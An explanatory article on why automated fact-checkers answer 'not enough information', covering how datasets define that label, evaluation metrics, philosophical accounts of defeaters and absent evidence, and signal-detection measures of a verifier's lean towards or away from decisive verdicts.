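# Sceptical bias in automated fact-checkers: why models answer "not enough information" when evidence is only loosely related

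## What an automated fact-checker does and what its verdicts mean

Automated fact-checkers are programs that compare a claim with written evidence and judge whether the evidence supports it. Researchers build them mainly to help journalists, content moderators and scientists, who encounter more claims than they can check by hand. Most systems choose among three verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, the evidence refutes it, or there is not enough information (NEI). The first two verdicts are decisive, while NEI leaves the claim open.

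A system can make two kinds of error with the third verdict, NEI. It may answer NEI when its evidence settles the claim, and if this leads it to answer NEI more often than the correct labels warrant, it has a sceptical bias. It may also declare a claim supported or refuted when its evidence is only about the same subject, which is an unwarranted decisive verdict. Whether an answer counts as either error depends on what NEI means, and researchers have defined it in more than one way.

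### From claim to verdict

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos et al., 2018) set the pattern for many later systems. Its program finds documents related to a claim, picks out the sentences that look most useful, and classifies the claim based on them. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba et al., 2026) describes a current version with a language model as the judge and illustrates it with an invented claim, "The founder of Acme was born in France." Three passages together settle the claim. The first names Mira as Acme's founder, the second gives Alder as her birthplace, and the third places Alder in France.

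The program first turns the claim into a search query. It runs one search that matches words and another that compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It then merges the two rankings and keeps up to 40 candidate passages. The passage about Acme's founder should be easy to find. The one about Alder is harder to find because "France" is the only significant word it shares with the claim. A second model scores every candidate against the claim, and the program keeps a packet of at most eight passages. The judge reads the claim and the packet and returns a verdict, the passages it relies on and a short justification. A final check can replace a decisive verdict with NEI if the rest of the judge's reply does not support it.

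The right verdict is "supported" when all three passages are in the packet. If the search misses the third, the judge has evidence that Mira comes from Alder but none of where Alder is. The right verdict is then "not enough information", although nothing about Mira or the claim has changed.

### NEI describes a claim together with its evidence

*Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) writes each test case as (c, E, y), where c is the claim, E is the set of evidence and y is the label. The label "not enough information" (NEI) is a property of the pair (c, E), so both true and false claims can correctly receive it.

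For example, Sarrouti, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence-based Fact-Checking of Health-related Claims*, use a statement from a scientific abstract that bats or pangolins might be the original hosts of the coronavirus, judging by genome comparisons. The statement supports the claim that the virus may have originated in bats or pangolins, and it refutes the claim that COVID-19 has no natural origin. For a third claim, that the first known cases were in Wuhan, the label is "neutral", which is this dataset's name for NEI. Most readers know the third claim is true, but the label is neutral because the statement about bats and pangolins is not evidence for or against it.

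The same claim can also get a different verdict when the evidence changes, so Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fact or Fiction*, labelled pairs of a claim and a research abstract. They point out that determining whether a scientific claim is true outright would take a systematic review by a team of experts.

Annotation conventions differ on how strong evidence must be to justify a decisive verdict instead of NEI. Thorne and colleagues told their annotators to err on the side of caution. They reasoned that a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because people can hold two citizenships, so the label should be NEI. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) uses the same claim to illustrate the opposite ruling. Its annotators may choose "refuted", because so much information about Shakira exists that a Canadian connection would have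 turned up. They are asked to choose NEI where real doubt remains, as with a claim that Kenya's Covid curfew was its first nationwide curfew since independence, because an earlier curfew could have left no trace online. A verifier that follows the cautious rule will look sceptical on data labelled under the looser one.

Verdict rules also differ for claims with two parts. If the evidence supports one part and doesn't address the other, Schlichtkrull and colleagues prescribe NEI for the whole claim, whereas Sarrouti and colleagues prescribe "supports".

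AVeriTeC also has a fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". It covers claims on which sources disagree, and claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving something out, such as "Alice has never lost an election" when Alice has only ever run unopposed. Datasets with three labels have no equivalent. When the judge in the system of Pavlíček and colleagues returns "conflicting evidence" on one of these datasets, the program records NEI, so NEI can mean either that the evidence conflicts or that there isn't enough of it.

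### Two kinds of verifier, and what they already know

The verifier gives the verdict. One common kind is a fairly small classifier that researchers fine-tune, meaning they take a language model already trained on general text and train it further on labelled pairs of claim and evidence. Wadden and colleagues built theirs on BERT, a text-encoding model from Google. It takes the selected sentences and the claim as one string and outputs a probability for each of the three labels. Such a classifier learns what "not enough information" (NEI) means from the NEI examples in its training data, so its verdicts depend heavily on how researchers construct those examples.

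The alternative is to prompt a large language model to judge the claim, which requires no labelled examples. How the model applies the label "not enough information" (NEI) depends on the wording of the prompt and on its earlier training. The model may also decline to give any verdict, which is different from answering NEI.

Large models can also draw on parametric knowledge, which is what a model retains from training in its parameters (the numerical weights that training adjusts) and can use without being given any evidence. Kumar (2026), in *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification*, gave several models the claim "Statins increase blood cholesterol" with an empty evidence field. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, answered "refuted". Statins do lower cholesterol, but the verdict was wrong because there was no evidence to refute the claim. A smaller model that Kumar had fine-tuned answered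 NEI. Kumar credits the fine-tuning with teaching it to attend to evidence, but the paper also offers a simpler explanation. Every NEI case in that model's training data had an empty evidence field, so the model could have learned to answer NEI whenever the field was blank.

In *ClaimCheck* (2025), GPT-4o judged the 500 claims of AVeriTeC's development set with no evidence to supplement its parametric knowledge, the facts it retained from training, and got 53.2% right. InFact, a system that runs on the same model but consults evidence, reached 72.4%. A program that always answered "refuted" would have scored 61.0%, because that share of the claims carries that label. Some of GPT-4o's score surely comes from knowledge, but accuracy on such a lopsided set cannot separate knowledge from guessing that the claims fact-checkers pick are usually false.

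### Five datasets and the origin of their NEI cases

FEVER contains 185,445 claims that annotators wrote by extracting facts from Wikipedia and altering many of them. In a separate step, annotators compared each claim with Wikipedia and chose "not enough information" (NEI) when no amount of information there could settle it. They attached no passages to the NEI claims, so anyone training a verifier on FEVER has to supply one for each.

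SciFact, a dataset by Wadden and colleagues, has 1,409 claims, which annotators wrote from citing sentences in scientific articles. An expert then negated some of them to create claims that an abstract would refute. For the 516 "not enough information" (NEI) claims, annotators found no evidence in the cited abstract that supported or refuted the claim. A verifier that reads the whole abstract for one of these claims therefore often gets text close to the claim's subject, while one that reads only the sentences marked as evidence has no text to read.

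HealthVer, a dataset from Sarrouti and colleagues, matches 1,855 claims about COVID-19 with statements from scientific abstracts, making 14,330 pairs. The team took the claims from search-engine snippets. For the neutral label, they encouraged annotators to select sentences that are relevant to the claim but don't contain enough information to decide whether it is true. Many of the dataset's "not enough information" (NEI) cases are therefore hard NEI, where the evidence is close to the claim but still insufficient.

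CovidFact has no "not enough information" (NEI) cases, so any NEI verdict on it counts as an error, which is sometimes unfair. Saakyan, Chakrabarty and Muresan (2021), in *COVID-Fact*, collected 1,296 supported claims from a moderated Reddit forum and generated 2,790 refuted ones automatically by replacing an important word with one of opposite meaning. For example, a claim that closed environments "facilitate" transmission became a claim that they "prevent" it. The team filtered the altered claims with a contradiction score, but in a test sample, crowd workers judged that about a quarter of the claims that passed the chosen threshold did not contradict the original. One published example changes "rare allergic reactions" to "systemic allergic reactions", although a reaction can be both rare and systemic.

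AVeriTeC has 4,568 claims from the articles of 50 fact-checking organisations, with evidence from the web written as questions and answers. Its label "not enough evidence" corresponds to NEI, and annotators use it when they cannot find adequate evidence or when the evidence leaves some aspect of the claim open. Only 6.2% of the 1,000 test claims have that label, while 62.0% are labelled refuted, so any NEI result is based on about sixty claims.

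NEI means different things in different datasets. *Comparing Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification* (2024) excludes NEI claims from its experiments because some health datasets lack the label and the others define it differently. In HealthFC, one of these datasets, NEI means that no clinical trial has produced conclusive evidence, so the label describes the state of medical evidence rather than any particular passage.

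### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a verifier judges 300 pairs, 100 for each correct label, with these invented results:

| Correct label | Verdict "supported" | Verdict "refuted" | Verdict NEI | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Supported | 60 | 5 | 35 | 100 |
| Refuted | 5 | 65 | 30 | 100 |
| NEI | 10 | 5 | 85 | 100 |
| Total | 75 | 75 | 150 | 300 |

Precision is the share of a given verdict that is correct. The verifier answered NEI 150 times and was right 85 times, so its NEI precision is 85/150, or 0.57. Recall is the share of cases with a given label that the verifier identifies correctly. For NEI, that is 85 of 100, or 0.85. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.68 here. The F1 scores for "supported" and "refuted" are 0.69 and 0.74. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of all three scores, 0.70.

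This imaginary verifier answers NEI too often, giving that verdict to 65 of the 200 pairs whose evidence was decisive. Its NEI F1 of 0.68 does not show this bias, because F1 stays the same if precision and recall are swapped. A verifier with a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.57, rather than 0.57 and 0.85, would also score 0.68, but it would give decisive verdicts on many of the true NEI cases.

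Macro-F1 protects against lopsided data because it counts each label equally. A program that always answers "refuted" gets 61% accuracy on AVeriTeC's development set but a macro-F1 of only about 0.19. On HealthVer, Kumar reports a macro-F1 of 65.2 (on a scale of 0 to 100) for Mistral-7B, a small open model fine-tuned on 1,008 pairs, against 53.2 for a prompted GPT-4o and 42.4 for a prompted GPT-5. Kumar ran the two OpenAI models with minimal reasoning, so the gap doesn't indicate how well they could do with more reasoning.

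Some evaluations give no direct credit for a correct "not enough information" (NEI) verdict. *SciFact-Open* (2022) measures precision and recall only for abstracts that support or refute a claim, so a correct NEI adds to neither. Precision falls when a model answers "supports" or "refutes" without enough evidence, and recall falls when it answers NEI despite having enough.

### "Unproven" among human fact-checkers

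Several fact-checking organisations have a rating that resembles NEI. Snopes, an American site, uses *Unproven* when its staff have examined the available evidence and could not rate a claim true or false because the evidence was inconclusive or contradictory. AVeriTeC has separate labels for these two cases. The definition in *Verdicts*, from Australia's AAP FactCheck, is narrower and mentions only a lack of evidence. The scheme in Namibia Fact Check's *We’re launching our revised and updated ratings* uses "no data" when staff could find or obtain nothing, and "unproven" for claims they assessed but could not prove. Qiu and colleagues urge builders of machine benchmarks to make much the same distinction.

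Other fact-checkers place the burden of proof on the person making the statement, as *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013) does. The American site's six ratings at that time ran from "True" to "Pants on Fire" and did not include "unproven", so if it rated a claim that nobody could back up, it had to use one of those six. Schlichtkrull and colleagues observe that many agencies rate a claim false when no supporting evidence exists, even if they have nothing that refutes it. The Tanzanian organisation Nukta Fakti also expects the claimant to supply the proof, but it rates a claim it cannot settle as unproven, according to its *How we rate claims*. Annotators for AVeriTeC were instructed to override the agencies and label unsupported claims "not enough evidence", unless what they found made the claim unlikely. A verifier trained on the agencies' own ratings could instead learn to treat missing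 support as refutation.

Even when a journalist and an automated fact-checker word their verdicts the same way, the verdicts cover different amounts of evidence. A journalist who rates a claim unproven has searched for evidence and is reporting on what is available. An automated verdict of "not enough information" covers only the passages the system was given, at most eight in the system by Pavlíček and colleagues, and one more passage can be enough to overturn it.

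## Related, sufficient, refuting and undermining evidence

How one more passage changes a verdict depends on how the passage relates to the claim. A passage is related if it is on the same subject as the claim, whether or not it bears on the claim's truth. It is sufficient if a competent reader could conclude from it that the claim is supported or refuted. Many related passages are not sufficient. Some are silent, leaving the whole claim open. Others are partial, settling only part of the claim or some of the cases it covers. An undermining passage exposes a gap in the reasoning from a source to the claim without stating that the claim is false.

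### One claim and six passages

Suppose someone claims that most adults in Larkby, an invented town, want its swimming pool reopened. The table lists six invented passages and the right verdict on the claim given each one alone. The last column gives the right verdict when the verifier also reads the council's survey.

| Passage | Relation to the claim | Verdict on the passage alone | Verdict beside the council's survey |
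|---|---|---|---|
| High tide at Ellsmouth comes about 50 minutes later each day. | Off-topic | NEI | Supported |
| Larkby's pool opened in 1962 and closed when its boiler failed. | Same subject, silent | NEI | Supported |
| In a random sample of Larkby's over-65s, 70% wanted the pool reopened. | Partial | NEI | Supported |
| A council survey in June found that 68% of Larkby's adults want the pool reopened. | Supporting | Supported | – |
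| In Larkby's June referendum, nine in ten adults voted, and 61% of them chose to keep the pool shut. | Refuting | Refuted | Refuted, or "conflicting evidence" where that label exists |
| The council handed out its June survey at the swimming club's annual dinner. | Undermining | NEI | NEI |

The sentence about tides has nothing to do with Larkby, and few verifiers would have trouble with it. The sentence about the pool's history is harder to judge because it shares "Larkby" and "pool" with the claim. A search program would probably rank it highly, but it doesn't mention what anyone wants. The sample of over-65s bears on the claim but leaves out younger adults, who could well disagree.

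The council's survey supports the claim if the reader trusts that the council surveyed a representative sample of the town. The referendum refutes the claim, but the reader has to do some arithmetic to see this. 61% of nine-tenths of the adults is about 55% of all adults, so those who want the pool reopened must be a minority.

The note about the dinner gets NEI by itself because it only describes how the council ran a survey, and most adults in Larkby may want the pool back regardless of who filled in the forms. Combined with the survey, however, the note removes the only reason to answer "supported", since guests at a swimming club's dinner are more likely than most people to want a pool.

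Partial evidence can be very close to sufficient. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) deleted a sentence or an optional phrase from the evidence for claims in existing datasets, then asked annotators whether the rest was still enough. One claim dates Arthur Jeffrey Dempster's discovery of uranium-235 to 2005, and the evidence refutes it by giving the year as 1935. Without the year, the evidence still names Dempster but no longer conflicts with the claim. Three fine-tuned classifiers detected that information was missing in 63% of cases where the deleted detail was part of a date, but in only 21% where it was an adverb. The classifiers were BERT and two closely related models, so these figures are a poor guide to current models.

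### Reasons against a claim and reasons against an inference

Philosophers have a standard account of the difference between the referendum and the dinner. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, John Pollock studies reasoning whose conclusion a person may have to withdraw after learning something new, even though the original premises still hold. He calls the new information a defeater.

A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny a conclusion. Someone who has seen only white swans has a reason to believe that all swans are white. If Herbert, an ornithologist, tells them that some are not, his report is a rebutting defeater. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. If Simon, whom they trust, says that Herbert is incompetent, they should stop relying on Herbert's report. But this gives them no reason to think the report is false, because an incompetent ornithologist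 can be right by accident.

Sturgeon's *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar* gives the orthodox definitions. If x is a reason to believe p, then y is a defeater for x when x and y together are not a reason to believe p. The defeater is rebutting if y is also a reason to believe not-p. Sturgeon's example of an undercutting defeater resembles the Larkby survey. A pollster asks 1,000 randomly chosen Texan voters how they will vote, and 87% answer Republican, which is a reason to believe that roughly 87% of Texans will vote Republican. The pollster then learns that the respondents chose their answers by flipping coins. This takes away the reason but has no bearing on how Texans will vote.

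The same structure creates a difficulty for automated fact-checkers. Write V(c, E) for the correct verdict on claim c given the evidence E, and let s be the survey, d the dinner and t the tides:

- V(c, {s}) = supported, V(c, {d}) = NEI and V(c, {t}) = NEI
- V(c, {s, t}) = supported
- V(c, {s, d}) = NEI

The dinner and the tides get the same label on their own, but they have different effects when a verifier reads them with the survey. A program that labels each passage separately and then combines only the labels will therefore get one of the two pairs wrong, even if every label is correct. To get both pairs right, the verifier has to read the passages together.

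A further passage can restore the original verdict. In Pollock's analysis, a defeater no longer counts once it is itself defeated. If the council's records show that the forms at the dinner belonged to a different survey, the claim about the pool is supported again. Pollock also holds that if two equally reliable people come in from outside, and one says it is raining while the other says it isn't, the listener should believe neither. In that case, a verifier with only three labels would have to answer NEI.

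Philosophers disagree about what else an undercutting defeater needs. Sturgeon describes a woman who judges milk partly by its smell but believes that smell plays no part. Someone she trusts tells her that she is having random hallucinations of smell. On a simplified version of Pollock's account, this news should undercut her belief that the milk is fine. Sturgeon thinks she is rational to keep the belief, because she does not think it rests on smell. Melis (2016), in *Undermining Defeat and Propositional Justification*, similarly argues that such defeaters work through a person's commitment that a belief rests on a particular source or process. Casullo (2018), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, rejects Sturgeon's objections and his view that the two kinds of defeater work in fundamentally different ways.

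A practical problem related to this disagreement arises when the survey is missing from the packet. The note about the dinner then matters only to a reader who knows that the person making the claim relied on that survey. The same is true of many claims that misrepresent a scientific study, such as those in the MissciPlus dataset.

### When silence counts as evidence

A verifier must also decide what to conclude when its evidence does not mention something that the claim asserts. Silence counts against a claim to the extent that the source would have recorded the fact if it were true. Probability theory makes this exact:

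odds that the claim is true, after silence = odds before × P(silence if true) / P(silence if false)

Suppose the claim is that Larkby's council has approved flats on the site of the pool, and a reader starts with even odds. The council's official register lists 99% of approvals and never lists a false one. If the register has no entry for the flats, the likelihood ratio is 0.01 / 1, and the odds become 100 to 1 against the claim. Now suppose the reader has only eight passages from a web search, which together would mention a real approval 10% of the time. If none of them mentions one, the ratio is 0.9 / 1, and the odds are only 10 to 9 against. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a missing entry in a nearly complete register can justify "refuted", while finding no mention in an open collection justifies only NEI. AVeriTeC's ruling that Shakira is not Canadian depends on this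 reasoning.

Some builders of automated fact-checkers forbid them to judge a claim false merely because the evidence doesn't mention it. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three language models write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles without consulting any source. They then split sampled articles into short claims and had GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, check them against Wikipedia or a list of approved websites.

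Their prompt allows the judge to answer "supported" only if the evidence states the claim or directly implies it, and "refuted" only if the evidence explicitly states something logically incompatible with the claim. Everything else is "insufficient", their term for NEI, including evidence that addresses only part of the claim. In the prompt's example, the claim is that a school dates from 1920. Evidence that it dates from 1850 refutes the claim, while evidence that it is in Paris and offers art programmes is insufficient.

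The judge did not always follow its instructions, so Saeed and Razniewski wrote their program to look for phrases such as "does not mention" in the judge's explanation and change "refuted" to "insufficient" when it finds one. It changed 2.3% of the initial "refuted" verdicts. A human annotator checked a sample of verdicts based on Wikipedia and agreed with 82% of the "refuted" verdicts, 88% of the "supported" ones and 94% of the "insufficient" ones. Saeed and Razniewski explain that people and judges disagree most about whether evidence contradicts a claim or merely fails to mention it.

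Their rule prevents a common mistake, but it also means that false claims can be counted as insufficient. In articles by OpenAI's GPT-5 mini on subjects that Wikipedia covers, the judge found 68.4% of claims supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% insufficient. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the main problem is unverifiable claims rather than false ones. But suppose the model invents a minor award for a scientist. No source is likely to state that she never won it, so the judge would label the claim insufficient. If the model gives her a Nobel Prize instead, and her full Wikipedia biography doesn't mention one, that is strong evidence that she did not win it, but the judge must still answer "insufficient". The 1.2% therefore includes only claims that the judge found a source to contradict, and the share of false claims could be considerably higher.

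### How much a verifier may infer

How to treat silence is part of a wider dispute over how far a verifier may go beyond the literal text. There is a good case for allowing some inference, because people rarely word claims the way sources do, and even Larkby's referendum refutes the claim only after a calculation. A verifier that accepted only explicit statements would answer NEI to many claims that its evidence settles. But each added inference can bring in an assumption that the evidence doesn't contain, perhaps from the model's parametric knowledge, and the user may have no way of noticing it.

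People also draw this line in different places. Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, measured this disagreement while building the first version of AmbiFC, a dataset of nearly 11,000 claims. Workers wrote the claims by turning search-engine users' yes-or-no questions into statements. Annotators then read sections of a relevant Wikipedia article, marked any sentence sufficient to persuade them that the claim was true or false, and gave a verdict on the whole section. Two people read each section, and three more did if the first readings turned up supporting or refuting evidence.

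The annotators agreed perfectly on 63,201 sections. They disagreed between "supported" and "neutral", AmbiFC's label for NEI, on 20,366 sections, between "refuted" and "neutral" on 10,778, and between "supported" and "refuted" on only 6,248. Disagreements about whether the evidence was sufficient were about five times as common as disagreements about whether it supported or refuted the claim. The sections with perfect agreement probably include many easy neutral ones, since a section that both initial annotators called neutral got no more annotators. Fleiss's kappa, a measure on which 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.36 overall and 0.52 for the introductions of Wikipedia articles, which are denser in information.

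Some of this disagreement comes from the claims. For example, "The legal drinking age is 18" is true in the UK but false in the US. In AmbiFC, 15% of claims had at least one section that supported them and another that refuted them. Annotators also marked both supporting and refuting sentences in 23.1% of the refuting sections, so a program that retrieves a single sentence may find one that supports a claim that the section refutes.

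Other cases depend on how strictly people read. One claim is that sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild, and the evidence is that sweet sausage differs from mild in having added sweet basil. On a strict reading, the evidence refutes the claim, but someone who thinks a little basil makes no difference might not be persuaded.

Thorne and colleagues used a statistical model to settle on one label per section, and they discarded the most uncertain 5% of annotations. The final label does not show whether all five readers agreed or only three did. An NEI answer is much less clearly wrong when two of the five readers also chose NEI than when all five found support. A verifier that answers NEI unless the evidence is close to proof will also look sceptical on AmbiFC, because the labels record what persuaded people.

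Staliunaite and Vlachos (2025), in *Dis2Dis*, argue that when people genuinely disagree about the verdict on an ambiguous claim, a system should explain the ambiguity instead of predicting a label. In their approach, the system edits the claim to spell out an interpretation that the evidence clearly supports. For instance, it could change the claim about drinking to "The legal drinking age in the UK is 18." The new claim has a clear verdict, but it may not be what the original speaker meant.

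### When no counter-evidence exists

Reading the evidence more carefully cannot help if nobody has written anything that contradicts the claim. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, argue that this is normal for real misinformation. One example is the claim that producing COVID-19 vaccines could kill 500,000 sharks. Reliable outlets would probably have reported this if it were true, but because it was false, nobody had a reason to deny it until fact-checkers took up the claim. They refuted it by showing that it relied on a false assumption about the use of squalene, a substance harvested from sharks.

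Glockner and colleagues distinguish two kinds of counter-evidence. Global counter-evidence makes it impossible for the claim to be true. Local counter-evidence attacks the reasoning behind the claim, and works only with what they call a source guarantee, an assurance that the evidence is, or refers to, the claimant's reason for making the claim. Their example is a claim that the Biden administration would start "spying" on bank accounts, which misread tax legislation. The legislation does not specifically refute the claim, so it is useless as counter-evidence to anyone who does not know that the claim came from it. In Pollock's terms, global counter-evidence is a rebutting defeater and local counter-evidence is an undercutting one. The source guarantee supplies the link that Melis thinks an undercutting defeater needs.

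To find out how often fact-checkers need that link, Glockner and colleagues read the articles behind 100 misinformation claims, half from PolitiFact and half from Snopes. They set aside 25 that involved such things as scam websites or manipulated images. The fact-checkers had refuted the other 75 as follows:

| How the fact-checkers refuted the claim | Claims | Source guarantee needed? |
|---|---:|---|
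| Global counter-evidence | 20 | No |
| Local counter-evidence | 35 | Yes |
| Tracing the claim to a source that is not credible, such as satire | 14 | Yes |
| Finding no trusted evidence for the claim | 5 | No |
| Relying entirely on expert statements | 1 | No |

An interview transcript is enough to refute the claim that Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, was never asked about the coronavirus, because it shows him being asked. The fact-checkers had no comparable official statistics that would settle the claim that 90% of rural women in Morocco are illiterate. They rejected it because its source was a decade-old request report from USAID, the American aid agency. For five claims they relied on the absence of trusted support, an inference that LLMpedia's judge is not allowed to make.

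An automated system that searches with only the wording of the claim has trouble obtaining a source guarantee. It would need information that the shark claim depends on a mistake about squalene to recognise a passage about squalene as relevant. Glockner and colleagues call this circular, because the system must already have identified the claim as false to find the evidence that refutes it. The system can avoid this circularity if it gets the link another way, for example from the post in which the claim appeared or from a source the claimant cites.

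Benchmarks can hide the problem because they can include counter-evidence from a fact-checker's article on the claim, and no such article would exist yet for a new claim. Glockner and colleagues detected such leaked evidence for 69.7% of the 16,244 misinformation claims in MultiFC, a large dataset that pairs fact-checked claims with web search results. A BERT classifier they trained on claims from PolitiFact got 59% right when the evidence had leaked and 26% when they detected no leak. The effect remained when they compared leaked and unleaked evidence for the same claims.

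Even the evidence that professional fact-checkers use can look uninformative in isolation. Glockner and colleagues cite a dataset of evidence passages from Snopes articles in which annotators found no stance towards the claim in 45.5% of cases. They suggest that many of these passages helped to disprove the claimant's reasoning but had little direct connection to the claim.

A system that can refute a claim only by finding a contradiction could therefore have refuted at most 20 of the 75 claims in the way the fact-checkers did. It should answer NEI on most of the others, and that would not be sceptical bias, because the evidence it can recognise does not settle the claim. The proportion may differ elsewhere, since the sample is small and comes from two American sites with access to rich public records. The count also depends on some judgement about which strategy mattered most in each article.

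Showing that a claim has no basis is different from showing that it is false. Glockner and colleagues acknowledge that the fact-checkers never disproved the shark claim and rejected it because its reasoning failed. Rating such a claim "false" depends on a rule that the claimant must supply the proof. A system that has the claimant's source could instead check whether the claim follows from it, and could report that the shark claim is unfounded without having to find a document about the safety of sharks.

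## How to measure sceptical bias, and evidence of the opposite bias

Counting NEI answers cannot show whether a verifier is too sceptical, because NEI is often the right verdict. A fair test needs two groups of cases: decisive cases, which the dataset labels supported or refuted, and NEI cases. The verifier can make a different error on each:

- false NEI rate = NEI answers on decisive cases / all decisive cases
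- unwarranted decisive rate = decisive verdicts on NEI cases / all NEI cases

For the imaginary verifier in the first section, the two rates are 65/200, or 32.5%, and 15/100, or 15%.

When a verifier can give only three verdicts, the unwarranted decisive rate is 1 minus NEI recall. A program that always answers NEI therefore has perfect NEI recall and an unwarranted decisive rate of 0. Only its false NEI rate, which is 100%, shows that it is useless. Testing a model only on insufficient evidence thus rewards blanket scepticism, while a dataset with no NEI cases, such as CovidFact, rewards a program that never answers NEI.

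A verifier can have a high false NEI rate without being biased, because it may be bad at telling sufficient evidence from insufficient evidence. It is biased if it can tell them apart well but needs a great deal of evidence before it answers anything other than NEI.

### Separating ability from inclination

Signal detection theory separates a verifier's ability to tell NEI cases from decisive ones from its inclination to answer NEI. Suppose a verifier gives each case a single score for how insufficient the evidence looks, and answers NEI when the score passes a threshold. The scores of NEI cases form one bell curve, and those of decisive cases form another, centred lower. The distance between the curves measures the verifier's ability, and the position of the threshold measures its inclination.

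*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models deciding when to act, gives the standard formulas for two curves of equal width:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here H, the hit rate, is NEI recall, and FA, the false-alarm rate, is the false NEI rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The distance between the curves in standard deviations is d′, which is 0 for a verifier that guesses. The criterion c (which stood for the claim in earlier formulas) is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the curves. A negative c means the verifier leans towards NEI, and a positive c means it leans towards decisive verdicts.

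Take a verifier with an NEI recall of 0.90 that also answers NEI on 0.30 of decisive cases:

- z(0.90) = 1.282 and z(0.30) = −0.524
- d′ = 1.282 + 0.524 ≈ 1.81
- c = −½ (1.282 − 0.524) ≈ −0.38

The first verifier separates the two groups fairly well and leans towards NEI. A second verifier with an NEI recall of 0.70 and a false NEI rate of 0.10 has the same d′ of 1.81, but its c is +0.38. Comparing only NEI recall would make the first verifier look better, although the two differ only in their thresholds.

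Researchers use the same measures for other kinds of withholding. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether AI agents hold back from tasks they should not carry out. Between two generations of DeepSeek's models, d′ rose only from 1.27 to 1.32, while c rose from 0.49 to 0.76. The newer model was more inclined to act, but about as good at distinguishing tasks it should carry out from those it should not. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the formulas to refusals of unsafe requests. It uses a small correction for rates of exactly 0 or 1, where z is infinite, which the program that always answers NEI would also need.

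These measures treat "supported" and "refuted" as one response, so they don't show whether a verifier confuses the two. They also assume curves of equal width, and a single pair of rates is not enough to check that assumption. The best threshold depends on how common NEI cases are and how harmful each kind of error is, so a c of 0 is not always best.

### A lean towards "false" is a different bias

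In *Large Language Models are Skeptics*, an early study of scepticism in language models, Song, Yu and Yoon (2024) measured a tendency similar to sceptical bias but distinct from it. They took 2,290 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, a dataset that supplies background text for each question. They turned each question into a correct and an incorrect statement, then asked a model whether each statement was true or false according to the text. Both statements require the same knowledge, so a model with no bias towards either answer should make about as many mistakes on the correct statements as on the incorrect ones.

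All three models made more mistakes on the true statements. Song and colleagues then had each model paraphrase the text and the question before judging. The table gives error rates before and after both paraphrases, excluding "unknown" replies.

| Model | True statements judged false | False statements judged true | True judged false, after rewriting | False judged true, after rewriting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
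| Mistral 7B | 57% | 27% | 59% | 24% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 47% | 22% | 38% | 21% |
| GPT-4 | 26% | 18% | 45% | 10% |

Song and colleagues conclude that rewriting reduces wrong "false" answers in Mistral and ChatGPT. This is right for ChatGPT. Mistral's wrong "false" answers also fell, from 1,052 to 876, but its "unknown" answers to the same statements rose from 429 to 792. Its error rate on the statements it did judge rose slightly, so rewriting mainly made Mistral answer "unknown" more often.

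GPT-4 got much worse on true statements and better on false ones. With "false" as the response of interest, its d′ fell slightly, from 1.56 to 1.39, while c moved from −0.13 to −0.57, so most of the change is a stronger lean towards "false". Song and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 tended to report finding no relevant information while rewriting. It may have treated this as a reason to reject the statement.

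A lean towards "false" is not a sceptical bias, because "false" is a decisive verdict. When the evidence doesn't settle a claim, this lean produces the opposite error, which is to reject the claim instead of answering NEI. It can also lead to contradictions. ChatGPT rejected both the statement that quartz could be useful to people in a world without plants or oxygen and the statement that it could not, and one of those answers must be wrong. Answering NEI to both would be consistent, and correct if the text left the question open. On a dataset such as AVeriTeC, where most claims are refuted, a lean towards "refuted" raises accuracy and a lean towards NEI lowers it.

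The three models are now old, so the figures don't measure how current models behave. The paired design is still useful because it keeps the difficulty of the evidence nearly constant while the right answer changes.

### Systems that hardly ever find the NEI cases

Fact-checking systems that had to find their own evidence for real claims have more visibly made the opposite error, giving decisive verdicts that the evidence didn't justify. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which seven teams checked 1,000 new claims. Their systems had to run on a single graphics processor, use models with openly available weights and take no more than a minute per claim. No system scored above 0.1 on claims labelled NEI, where the average was 0.03, or on claims labelled "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking",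 where it was 0.02.

These scores depend on retrieval as well as the verdict, so they are not NEI recall. A system got credit for a correct verdict only if it had also retrieved about half or more of the facts in the annotators' evidence, as judged by a language model. This kept every score low, and supported and refuted claims averaged only 0.22 and 0.28. The scoring is also a poor fit for NEI, because labels are based on the annotators' evidence, not on what the system found. A system that found poor evidence for a refuted claim and sensibly answered NEI got no credit.

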